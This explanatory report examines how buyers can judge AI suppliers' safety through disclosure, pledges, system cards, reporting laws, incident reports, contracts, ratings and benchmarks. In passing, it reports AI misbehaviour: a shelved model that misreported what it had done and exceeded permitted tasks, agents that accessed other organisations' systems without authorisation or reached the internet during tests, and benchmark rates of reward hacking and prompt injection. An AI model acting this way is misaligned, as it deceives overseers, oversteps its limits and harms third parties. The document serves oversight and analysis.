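This argument assumes that suppliers know how safe they are and can prove it. It also assumes that buyers know the supplier has the information, notice when it is missing and draw the right conclusion. Frontier suppliers don't fully know how their models will fail, and outsiders can't easily verify much of what suppliers do know, so silence is a weaker sign of carelessness here than in the example. Publishing proof also has a cost. If that cost were equivalent to 15 points in the example, the supplier with a score of 30 would stay silent, because publishing would raise buyers' estimate of its score by only 10 points. Buyers could then no longer tell the two worst suppliers apart.

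Board (2009), in *Competition and Disclosure*, shows that unravelling can fail even when disclosure is free, because of competition between firms. In some cases only the high-quality firms disclose. A textbook model of price competition helps to explain why. Let buyers differ in how much they care about safety, with a taste for it spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let each value a service at its safety score multiplied by that taste. Running costs are zero. A monopolist with a score of *a* earns *a*/4. When a second supplier has a higher score, *b*, the less safe one earns

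*ab*(*b* − *a*)/(4*b* − *a*)².

In one example, a supplier has a safety score of 80, and buyers assume 50 if it doesn't publish its score. As a monopolist, it would earn 12.5 by staying silent and 20 by publishing, so it would publish. If a rival has already published a score of 90, publishing 80 would show buyers that the two services are nearly equal, and the resulting price war would leave the supplier earning only 0.92. If it stays silent, buyers who care most about safety pay more for the rival's service, while others buy the supplier's service, believing it to be worse. The supplier then earns 1.87, about twice as much as it would by publishing, and the rival's profit rises from 4.1 to 13.5.

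Other models also find that competing firms may withhold information about quality. Hotz and Xiao find that even when disclosure is free, firms with either high or low quality may keep silent, because better-informed buyers respond more to price, which pushes prices down. Janssen and Roy (2011), in *Strategic Disclosure and Signaling of Product Quality with Price Competition*, add that a firm can signal its quality through its price, so it has less need to publish anything. According to *Voluntary Quality Disclosure and Market Interaction*, competing firms reveal less than a monopolist would.

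Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) find that when disclosure is costly, two firms acting as a cartel disclose more than the same two firms competing. Disclosure lets the cartel raise the prices of both its products, while a competing firm gets only part of that benefit.

Whether suppliers disclose a quality also depends on whether buyers agree about what is better. All buyers prefer a model that leaks less data, but they disagree about how readily a model should refuse requests. *Horizontal Product Differentiation* (Janssen and Teteryanikova) studies qualities on which buyers' tastes differ, and finds that competition restores unravelling, the process that leads firms to disclose. A supplier may therefore be more willing to explain its refusal policy than to publish a leak rate slightly worse than its rival's.

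This work gives buyers a reason to be suspicious of silence in a small market, but it doesn't show that a larger market would be more open. Most of these results compare one firm with two, whereas for AI it would be more useful to compare three suppliers with ten. A silent supplier could also be fairly safe, as in the example above. If suppliers stay quiet because of price competition, a law that requires disclosure could help buyers. Board finds that such laws can increase competition and leave consumers better off, but reduce firms' profits.

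### A model of AI as a credence good

Publishing evidence may not be enough if few buyers understand it. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models this problem for AI. The paper is a March 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, although most of its algebra is simple enough to check.

Two suppliers each decide whether to offer a low-quality or a high-quality model. The better model makes fewer errors, which is worth *v* to each user, but it is slower, an inconvenience of ℓ to each user. The supplier also pays *c* more per user to run it, plus a fixed investment of *F*. Users prefer one supplier or the other with strength *t*, because of habit or the software they already use. A supplier with the better model can pay for truthful certification, but only a share λ of users understand it. That share starts at λ₀ and grows as the supplier buys more certification. The other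 users notice only that the better model is slower.

The suppliers choose quality first, then certification, then prices. Users who understand the certificate perceive a benefit of *v* − ℓ, and the others perceive a loss of ℓ. The average perceived advantage is therefore λ*v* − ℓ, where λ is the share of users who understand the certificate. Everyone who uses the better model gets the full benefit *v*, whether or not they expected it.

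The outcome depends on the fixed investment. The most a supplier would spend to be the only one with a high-quality model is

*F*ᴴ = *kB*²/[2(9*tk* − ρ²*v*²)] − *t*/2, where *B* = 3*t* − *c* − ℓ + λ₀*v*.

Here *k* measures how quickly certification gets more expensive, and ρ measures how well it increases understanding. A second limit, *F*ᴸ, is the most a supplier would spend to match a rival that already has a high-quality model. Both suppliers can settle on low quality if *F* is at least *F*ᴴ, and both can settle on high quality if *F* is at most *F*ᴸ. If *F* lies between the two limits and *F*ᴴ is higher, one supplier offers high quality and the other low quality. If *F* lies between them and *F*ᴸ is higher, the suppliers may both offer high quality or both offer low quality.

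If *v* = 3, ℓ = 0.2, *c* = 0.3, *t* = 1, *k* = 1 and ρ = 0.2, and 20 per cent of users can understand a certificate at the start, the limits are about 0.06 for *F*ᴴ and 0.07 for *F*ᴸ. If the better model needs an investment of 0.5, neither supplier will build it, even though the total gain if one of them did would be about 1.3 before the investment and 0.8 after it. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. If 60 per cent of users could understand certificates, the limits would be 0.57 and 0.37, and exactly one supplier would build the better model.

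The preprint describes three remedies for low quality. Clearer certification increases the share of users who will pay for quality. Legal liability makes low quality more expensive to supply, which works even if users know nothing about quality. A minimum standard bans low quality and is worthwhile when *v* − ℓ − *c* exceeds 2*F*, as it does in this example. Zhang and colleagues prefer to set minimum standards for particular uses, because a slow and reliable model may be a poor choice for low-stakes work.

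The model has only two suppliers, so it can't show what happens when their number changes. It suggests that users' willingness to switch suppliers helps little unless they understand quality. In the numerical example, doubling *t*, the strength of users' attachment to a supplier, lowers *F*ᴴ only from 0.056 to 0.055, while tripling the share of users who understand certificates raises *F*ᴴ tenfold.

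A few of the model's assumptions probably make the trap look worse than it is. In the model, users who don't understand a certificate ignore it, when in practice they might follow the advice of someone who does. The model also covers only one round of sales, so suppliers have no reputation to protect. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that AI users often never learn whether an answer was right. But the model leaves out harm to third parties, and including it would make the underinvestment worse.

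### Observations that would test each mechanism

Theory alone cannot settle the direction of the overall effect. Each mechanism does, however, predict something that buyers or researchers could look for.

| Mechanism | Effect of having fewer suppliers | Observation that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit at stake | Helps, if fewer suppliers means higher margins | Whether suppliers with higher margins have fewer serious failures for the amount of use |
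| Detection | Probably helps for faults that users can see; little effect on hidden conduct | How long outsiders take to find faults in widely used models and in less used ones |
| Threat to leave | Hurts, especially when buyers know little about the alternatives | How much spending a supplier loses after a serious failure becomes public, allowing for changes in price and capability |
| Price competition | Helps up to a point, by protecting the premium that supports reputation | Whether suppliers reduce safety spending after price cuts |
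| Depth of examination | Helps | Hours of independent testing per model, and the number of faults found |
| Points of comparison | Hurts, mostly when the number falls to two or one | Whether buyers who compare more suppliers choose ones that later have fewer failures |
| Shared failures | Hurts, though adding leading suppliers may not help much | How often a failure found in one supplier's model also appears in its rivals' models |
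| Voluntary disclosure | Unclear; one supplier may disclose more than two competing ones | Whether suppliers withhold results on measures where a rival has published a similar or better score |
| Understanding of certificates | No direct effect; depends on buyers' expertise | Whether buyers with expert staff pay more for certified products than other buyers do |

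## Which of a supplier's own actions tell buyers something about safety?

Suppliers of frontier models publish safety policies and test results, hold some models back, report accidents and sign contracts. For each of these actions, buyers can ask whether it would burden an unsafe supplier more than a safe one, whether an outsider can verify it, and whether the supplier can quietly reverse it.

The question about cost comes from Spence's condition for a working signal. A supplier can avoid the cost by falsely claiming to have taken an action, or by reversing it after the customer signs, so it also matters whether buyers can verify the action and whether the supplier can reverse it.

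Whether an action is evidence of safety is usually a matter of degree. Suppose a buyer thinks a supplier is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If safe suppliers take some action twice as often as unsafe ones, seeing it raises the chance that this supplier is safe from 50 to 67 per cent. If safe suppliers take it only 10 per cent more often, the chance rises to 52 per cent.

### The pledge that Anthropic removed

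A safety framework is a supplier's published plan for dealing with dangerous capabilities its models may develop. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI.

The best-known part of Anthropic's policy was a promise to stop if its safeguards didn't keep up with the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

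In principle, a pledge like this can separate safe suppliers from careless ones. Suppose a pause would cost any supplier $1 billion. A safe supplier, which prepares its safeguards early, has a 10 per cent chance of needing to pause, and a careless supplier has a 60 per cent chance. If both would keep the pledge, it costs the safe supplier $100 million on average and the careless one $600 million. If each would keep it only one time in 20 and could break it for free, the average costs fall to $5 million and $30 million. A careless supplier might well make the pledge at that price to gain a good reputation.

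Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. Its main reason, repeated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that the risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. It said its staff had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, because the science of testing wasn't good enough, and that governments had acted slowly. It also said that some safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to build, citing a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest of RAND's security standards is "currently not possible". According to Firstpost's *Anthropic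 no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Williams and Freund also point out that a company has an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold if crossing it triggers a very expensive duty. A strong pledge can therefore make a supplier's reports about its own models less reliable.

Critics reply that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong that defends the change, concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. A commenter answers that Anthropic employees told him explicitly, more than a dozen times, that the promise was binding. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that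 some now see no value in any developer's safety promises.

The promise was always weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't matching them. The first version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, but the second allowed it whenever a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Apart from the footnote, they already thought a pause was unlikely. They first criticized the change but came to prefer an honest policy to one that the company would not have followed.

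Anthropic's removal of the pledge is better evidence about how far to trust suppliers' promises than about how safe Anthropic is now. The company kept its existing protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and promised to try to match any rival's more effective safeguards at similar cost. Buyers have no good reason to conclude that Anthropic became less safe than a rival that never made such a pledge. But they should now give less weight to any supplier's promises when keeping them could mean losing its lead.

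Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to the policy, and newspapers covered this reversal widely. Even so, it cost the company fairly little business. On Menlo's figures, Anthropic's share of enterprise spending was higher in September 2026 than before the change, so it gained more business for other reasons than it lost over the pledge. The company issued four more versions of the policy by July. One of these, in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports. Frequent revision can strengthen a policy as well as weaken it, but a customer on a two-year contract can't assume that the policy it read when signing will still apply at the end.

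TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback* tells corporate buyers to treat suppliers' safety commitments as "a signal of intent, not a guarantee". That seems right for promises about the future. A supplier's description of safeguards already in use deserves somewhat more weight, because outsiders can test some of them, for example by trying to get past the filters, though they can't test how well the supplier protects its models' parameters from theft.

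### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a report that a supplier publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Safe and unsafe suppliers can both produce one easily, so buyers learn little from the fact that a supplier has published one. They may learn more from the results, since an unsafe supplier has to publish poor results, leave tests out or lie.

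Outsiders can repeat some of the tests on the version on sale, but usually not those run on earlier versions, on a model with its filters switched off, or on models that only the supplier's staff use. A supplier can also drop an embarrassing test from its next card without announcing it. A buyer can catch this by comparing each card with the previous one and asking about any missing tests.

Even an honest card may leave buyers unsure how risky a model is. Anthropic writes that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk of misuse is low, but that passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

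Since February 2026 Anthropic has also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that gives its overall assessment of risk and its reasons for going ahead. The reports cover some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund say no other frontier company does this in a structured way, and they consider it a real gain in openness. But they point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 required outside review only if a model was extremely capable and the company considered its report significantly redacted.

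### What a legal duty to report changes

Some reporting is now compulsory. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers, and a code of practice describes how they can meet them.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also publish and explain any material change to the framework within 30 days, which makes a quiet reversal illegal. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an unsafe supplier that claims to be safe takes a legal risk that a safe one doesn't. However, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a leading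 supplier.

Much of the information stays private. Under California's SB 53, developers send a state agency summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every quarter, and they may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Under the European code, developers send the full report on a model to the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer can therefore comply with the law without telling customers how often its model leaks their files.

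A legal duty to publish a safety report changes what buyers can infer when a supplier doesn't publish one. Suppose half of all suppliers are safe and that, without the law, 60 per cent of safe suppliers and 40 per cent of unsafe ones publish a report. A supplier that doesn't publish then has a 40 per cent chance of being safe. If the law raises those publication rates to 99 per cent and 80 per cent, that chance falls to about 5 per cent.

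| | Chance that a supplier is safe if it publishes | Chance that it is safe if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 60% | 40% |
| Duty to report | 55% | 5% |

When nearly every supplier publishes safety reports, publishing one is slightly weaker evidence of safety, but failing to publish is a much stronger warning sign. Buyers then have to read the reports. If suppliers can redact them, buyers also have to decide how to interpret the redactions, which may have a good security reason.

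A duty to report privately can also encourage publication. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that companies must give to California each quarter and to the EU in separate safety reports. Rivals therefore have to prepare most of this material anyway, and can't easily cite the effort of writing it as a reason to withhold it from customers. They may still fear comparison with a safer competitor, as in the models of disclosure described earlier.

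Suppliers sometimes support legal safety duties. TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026) reports that OpenAI called in September 2026 for mandatory national safety rules and backed several California bills, including one on independent safety assessments. An unsafe supplier has more to lose from a strict law, so supporting one would be some evidence of safety. This holds only if the supplier thinks the law is likely to pass, because even an unsafe supplier risks little by backing a law it expects to fail.

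### Why might a supplier hold back a model?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permitted tasks without checking back.

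The obvious explanation for OpenAI's cancelled release is that the company gave up sales to protect its customers and the public. The timing and the model's ability both support this. OpenAI announced the cancellation a day before its developer conference, where it has often presented new models. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help.

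But a model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, and a company that cared only about revenue might hold it back to avoid refunds and lost customers. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off OpenAI faced between a model that keeps going when a task gets difficult and one that stays within its permissions. Customers care about both. The decision to pause the release is therefore better evidence about harm to the buyer than about harm to other people, where a supplier's commercial interest differs more from the public's.

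Holding the model back may also have cost OpenAI little. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had added two other models to its range the week before and had more coming soon. If a shelved model would have earned $500 million, but buyers spend 80 per cent of that on the supplier's other models instead, the supplier gives up only $100 million.

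Two other reasons, a shortage of computing capacity and a desire for good publicity, are harder to rule out. A supplier without enough chips to serve a large model may prefer to call the delay a safety measure. In September 2026 OpenAI was under scrutiny for several incidents and was publicly calling for slower development, so visible restraint was useful to it. The coverage contains no direct evidence that either reason was decisive.

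Earlier in 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. This differs from OpenAI's decision because the danger came mostly from what the model did well, and most of the harm would have fallen on people who weren't customers. The restriction is harder to explain as the withdrawal of an inferior product. Limited capacity and publicity remain plausible motives, since a large model is expensive to run and a company gains some prestige from a model too powerful to sell to everyone. The selected customers also still pay, so a staged release gives up less revenue than a cancelled one.

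Later events can help buyers choose between these readings.

| Reading | What buyers would expect to see later |
|---|---|
| Caution | Release follows new safeguards or better results, ideally checked by outside testers |
| Inferior product | A more reliable replacement arrives quickly; the supplier says little about harm to others |
| Limited capacity | Access widens when new data centres open, with the same safeguards as before |
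| Publicity | The supplier gives few details and releases a similar model once attention has moved on |

Anyone can verify that a model isn't for sale, but outsiders can't see the full test results or whether the supplier's own staff still use the model. The supplier can also reverse its decision not to sell the model fairly quietly, by releasing a slightly altered version under another name.

Such an announcement also contains bad news, because OpenAI's training had produced a model that behaved worse than the one before it. OpenAI found the problem through its tests. A supplier with weaker tests might have released a similar model without knowing about the problem.

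### Incident reports measure detection as well as safety

The same difficulty arises when suppliers report accidents. In 2026, several disclosed that their models had accessed outside computer systems during tests. An Infosecurity Magazine article on the voluntary White House safety accord counts four cases in which Anthropic's models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and mentions testing incidents at OpenAI and Meta.

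It is tempting to rank suppliers by the number of incidents they report. But that number is a product of three things:

reported incidents = incidents × share detected × share disclosed.

Suppose one supplier has 20 incidents a year and detects 20 per cent of them, while another has 5 and detects 80 per cent. If both disclose everything they find, each reports 4. A buyer who counts reports will think they are equally safe, although the first has four times as many incidents. If the first supplier then improves its monitoring and detects half of its incidents, it will report 10 and look less safe than before, even though it still has 20.

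Buyers can often learn more from how an incident came to light than from the number of incidents. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's account of an attack on a platform for sharing AI models, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely cause. In a separate incident on 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

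This suggests that OpenAI's monitoring had improved, though there were only two incidents and the agents did different things. The two and a half hours between the alert and the end of the run are less reassuring, because an agent can do a lot in that time.

Full disclosure does more damage to an unsafe supplier because it has more to disclose. Outsiders can sometimes verify a report, especially when the victim has its own records, and the supplier can't take it back. But a supplier can leave out incidents that nobody else knows about, and there may be others it doesn't know about itself. Rai reports that OpenAI was reviewing what its newer models had done during testing, and that OpenAI said it might find more cases. Any it finds will add past events to its incident count.

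Buyers can improve the comparison by asking who noticed the incident first, how long the supplier took to stop it, and whether it happened again. They also need to know how much the supplier uses its agents, because four incidents in a million hours of use is a much better record than two in 100,000 hours. Buyers who avoid any supplier that reports an incident give suppliers a good reason to stop looking for incidents.

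### Why a promise to pay can work better than a statement

A contract can make a supplier pay when its product does harm. This is potentially the most informative action of all, because the promise automatically costs more to a supplier whose product fails more often. If a supplier promises to pay *L* after a bad failure, and the chance of one in a year is *p*, the promise costs it *pL* on average. Writing Δ again for the premium that buyers pay a supplier they believe to be safe, the promise separates the two suppliers when

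*p*(safe) × *L* < Δ < *p*(unsafe) × *L*.

An action can show buyers that a supplier is safe if the safe supplier can afford it and a careless one would lose money by copying it. In the hypothetical market used earlier, the safe supplier charges $90,000 a year and has costs of $80,000, while the careless one can charge only $30,000 if buyers recognise it. Suppose their chances of a bad failure are 0.5 per cent and 7 per cent a year, and that a failure costs the customer $1 million. A promise to cover the whole loss would cost the safe supplier an average of $5,000 a year, leaving it a profit of $5,000. The same promise would cost the careless supplier $70,000, more than the $60,000 it would gain by passing for safe. Buyers can therefore trust a supplier that makes the promise, even if they know nothing about how either model works.

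Suppliers' standard terms don't offer anything like this. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the services agreement OpenAI published in May 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about the product | None; customers take it "as is" | It will match its documentation in all material respects |
| Claims by third parties that the supplier will cover | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
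| Indirect losses, such as lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, except after gross negligence, wilful misconduct, or a breach of its security or confidentiality duties |
| Most the supplier will pay | The customer's fees for the past 12 months, apart from indemnities | The customer's payments for the past 12 months, apart from indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
| Changes to the terms | On 30 days' notice, but not retroactively | OpenAI can't materially weaken its indemnity for outputs without the customer's written agreement |

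An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal claims. Both suppliers offer one for claims that a model's output infringes a third party's copyright, but this has little to do with safety. It also no longer distinguishes the suppliers. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others already offered it when Anthropic followed near the end of 2023.

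The contracts leave the customer responsible for most other harm. Anthropic makes customers responsible for checking whether outputs suit their purpose. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions its agents take on their behalf. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that many technology contracts exclude liability for the losses that faulty agents are most likely to cause, including lost data and lost profits. It adds that some countries don't let suppliers exclude certain liabilities, such as for death or injury caused by negligence.

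These limits are common across the industry. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites data from TermScout, a contract-rating company, showing that 88 per cent of AI vendors cap their own liability, compared with 81 per cent of online software vendors generally. Minnesota Lawyer's *AI vendor contracts shift risk to businesses, lawyers warn* (2025) reports that disclaimers are getting broader.

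Buyers learn almost nothing about safety from a supplier's promise to pay for failures if the payment is capped at one year's fees. In the example, the careless supplier would owe at most $90,000 after a failure, or $6,300 a year on average, and would willingly pay that to gain $60,000. To keep it from copying the safe supplier's promise, the cap would have to be above about $857,000, or nine and a half times the annual fee. The safe supplier could afford a cap of up to $2 million.

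Even with a high cap, the promise can fail as a signal of safety. If customers can notice and prove only one bad failure in five, the careless supplier's expected cost on the $1 million loss falls from $70,000 to $14,000, and copying the promise becomes profitable again. The promise also means little if the supplier couldn't pay. A single flaw may hit many customers at once, and 10,000 claims of $1 million each would come to $10 billion. Even a safe supplier therefore has a sensible reason to insist on a cap, so buyers shouldn't take the usual one as a sign of carelessness. A customer with full cover might also take less care itself. And a contract that covers only the customer's losses gives the supplier no reason to prevent harm to anyone else.

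OpenAI's exception for gross negligence removes the liability cap only for a supplier that has behaved very badly, so it costs a careful company almost nothing. But a customer has to prove negligence inside a company it can't inspect. Both suppliers also send disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so other buyers may learn nothing from the outcome.

Large customers can negotiate liability terms. National Law Review suggests asking for liability caps at a multiple of the fees and for cover against biased or inaccurate outputs. If the supplier refuses, it suggests using the refusal to bargain for better error detection or human review. A buyer could also ask each supplier what it would charge for the same $1 million of cover. A supplier that expects few failures can afford to quote a low price. A high price is weaker evidence that a supplier expects many failures, because it may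 just be unsure how often its model fails.

### Ranking the actions

The ranking below is a judgement, and the middle ranks are close. Incident reports rank above compulsory safety reports because a victim or investigator may have separate evidence, whereas regulators mostly receive the supplier's own account. Withholding a release ranks above issuing a voluntary report because the supplier gives up at least some revenue. Standard contracts come last because the leading suppliers' terms are too similar for buyers to learn much from them.

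| Action, from most to least revealing | Costs an unsafe supplier more? | Can an outsider verify it? | Can the supplier quietly reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value promise to pay for harm | Yes, if customers can prove failures and the supplier can pay | Yes, from the contract | No, if the contract fixes it for the full term |
| Detailed incident report | Usually, because it has more to report | Sometimes, from the victim's records | No, but it can leave out the next incident |
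| Legally required safety report | Somewhat, through penalties for false statements | Partly; regulators see more than buyers | Not lawfully, though it can redact |
| Delayed or restricted release | Perhaps; the motive is often unclear | The delay, but not the reason for it | Yes, with a renamed model |
| Voluntary system card or risk report | A little, if it includes poor results | Some tests on public models | Yes, by dropping a test |
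| Pledge about future conduct | Only if breaking it is expensive | Rarely before the supplier has to act on it | Often openly, and at modest cost |
| Standard contract with a low cap | Hardly at all | Yes | Sometimes, on 30 days' notice |

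## Can public ratings and benchmarks rank suppliers by safety?

A buyer that can't inspect a supplier can still look up how outsiders rate it. Some ratings grade companies on their policies, openness and management of risk. Others test particular models, for example by counting how often an agent cheats on its task. A company's grade and its models' test results may disagree, because a company's policies and openness don't fully determine how its models behave.

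### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The fourth and latest edition, Summer 2026, came out in July, and the next is due around the end of the year if the index keeps to its usual schedule.

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

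| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
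| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three highest-scoring companies also receive 95 per cent of American enterprises' spending on model APIs, according to Menlo's figures. Their scores lie within 0.65 of a point of each other, and few of these buyers pay the companies with failing grades.

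The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the gaps at the top exceed the disagreement among the reviewers. But a rough calculation shows how much disagreement would put each gap in doubt. Suppose all seven reviewers graded both Anthropic and OpenAI, and let σ be the standard deviation of the leads they gave Anthropic. The average lead then has a standard error of σ/√7. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 is more than two standard errors only if σ is below 0.38 × √7 / 2, which is about 0.50, or half a letter grade. Experts who choose their own weights could easily differ by that much. The limit is 0.36 for OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind and 0.91 for Google DeepMind's lead over Meta, so the gap between the top three and the rest is considerably more reliable than the order among the three.

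The same three companies held the same places a year earlier, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave them scores of 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. This is some evidence that the order isn't due to chance. But the institute keeps most of its indicators from one edition to the next, so any bias in them would persist.

More than half of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from governance and information sharing. Converting the published letter grades back to numbers puts Anthropic 2.7 points ahead in total across the six domains, with 1.6 of those points coming from these two. All three leaders get a C+ for risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities. A buyer worried about leaked files or faulty agents should therefore read the domain grades before the overall grade.

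Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score is only 0.02 below the C+ cutoff.

### What a failing company has failed to do

The institute sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. All three companies with an overall F were among the four that did not answer, which fits the argument that buyers should worry when a supplier stays silent. But silence didn't decide the grade, since Z.ai scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba Cloud.

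Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Another records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. These indicators measure a company's cooperation with the institute and its views on policy, which have little to do with how often its models fail.

Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, came last. According to an AFP report carried by NDTV, the company answered that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models. This objection is partly valid, because a developer that publishes its model's parameters can't run filters on other people's machines or watch how they use their copies. Some indicators, such as whether a supplier prevents customers from removing its safeguards, also fit closed models better. But a developer of open models can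 still publish a safety framework, and the institute says Mistral hasn't. The institute also describes Mistral's results on safety benchmarks as weak. Z.ai and Alibaba, which also publish open models, scored more than twice as much as Mistral.

The four highest-scoring companies have all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development, as Anthropic did in February. The reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Buyers therefore have reason to give the frameworks domain less weight, but this doesn't help them choose among the four.

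The institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on public information, assumes that official reports are truthful, and often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their models' parameters, so the grades leave that out. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* concludes that the Index is more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products, which seems right. The Index also goes out of date quickly. The reviewers received their evidence five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI's C doesn't reflect that attack.

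### Testing the models

Tests of model behaviour measure something closer to what a customer buys. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that safety benchmarks have expanded, but work on responsible AI as a whole isn't keeping up with deployment.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, announced its Frontier Hazard Tracker in early December 2026. It compares leading models on 17 tests, including 12 new ones introduced with the chip maker Nvidia. The tests cover cybersecurity, data protection, content safety, bias and how models deal with people. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large safety differences between models acting as agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

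Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives results for two of the dangers, reward hacking and prompt injection. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer key. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, to make the model obey them.

| Test | Lowest rates reported | Highest rates reported |
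|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 4.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8%; Grok 4.7, 50.9% |
| Successful prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.5% | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3%; Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64.7% |

Google has the worst model in the first row and the best in the second, so its rank among suppliers depends on which of its models and which danger the buyer is considering.

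The reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4 per cent. A single scenario could therefore account for the 3.3-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. It would take at least 13 scenarios to produce the 50.1-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7.

Gray Swan isn't fully independent of the companies it tests. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model has the lowest reward-hacking rate. But Nvidia, which helped create most of the tests, has the worst reported result for prompt injection, so it at least doesn't seem to have skewed them in its own favour.

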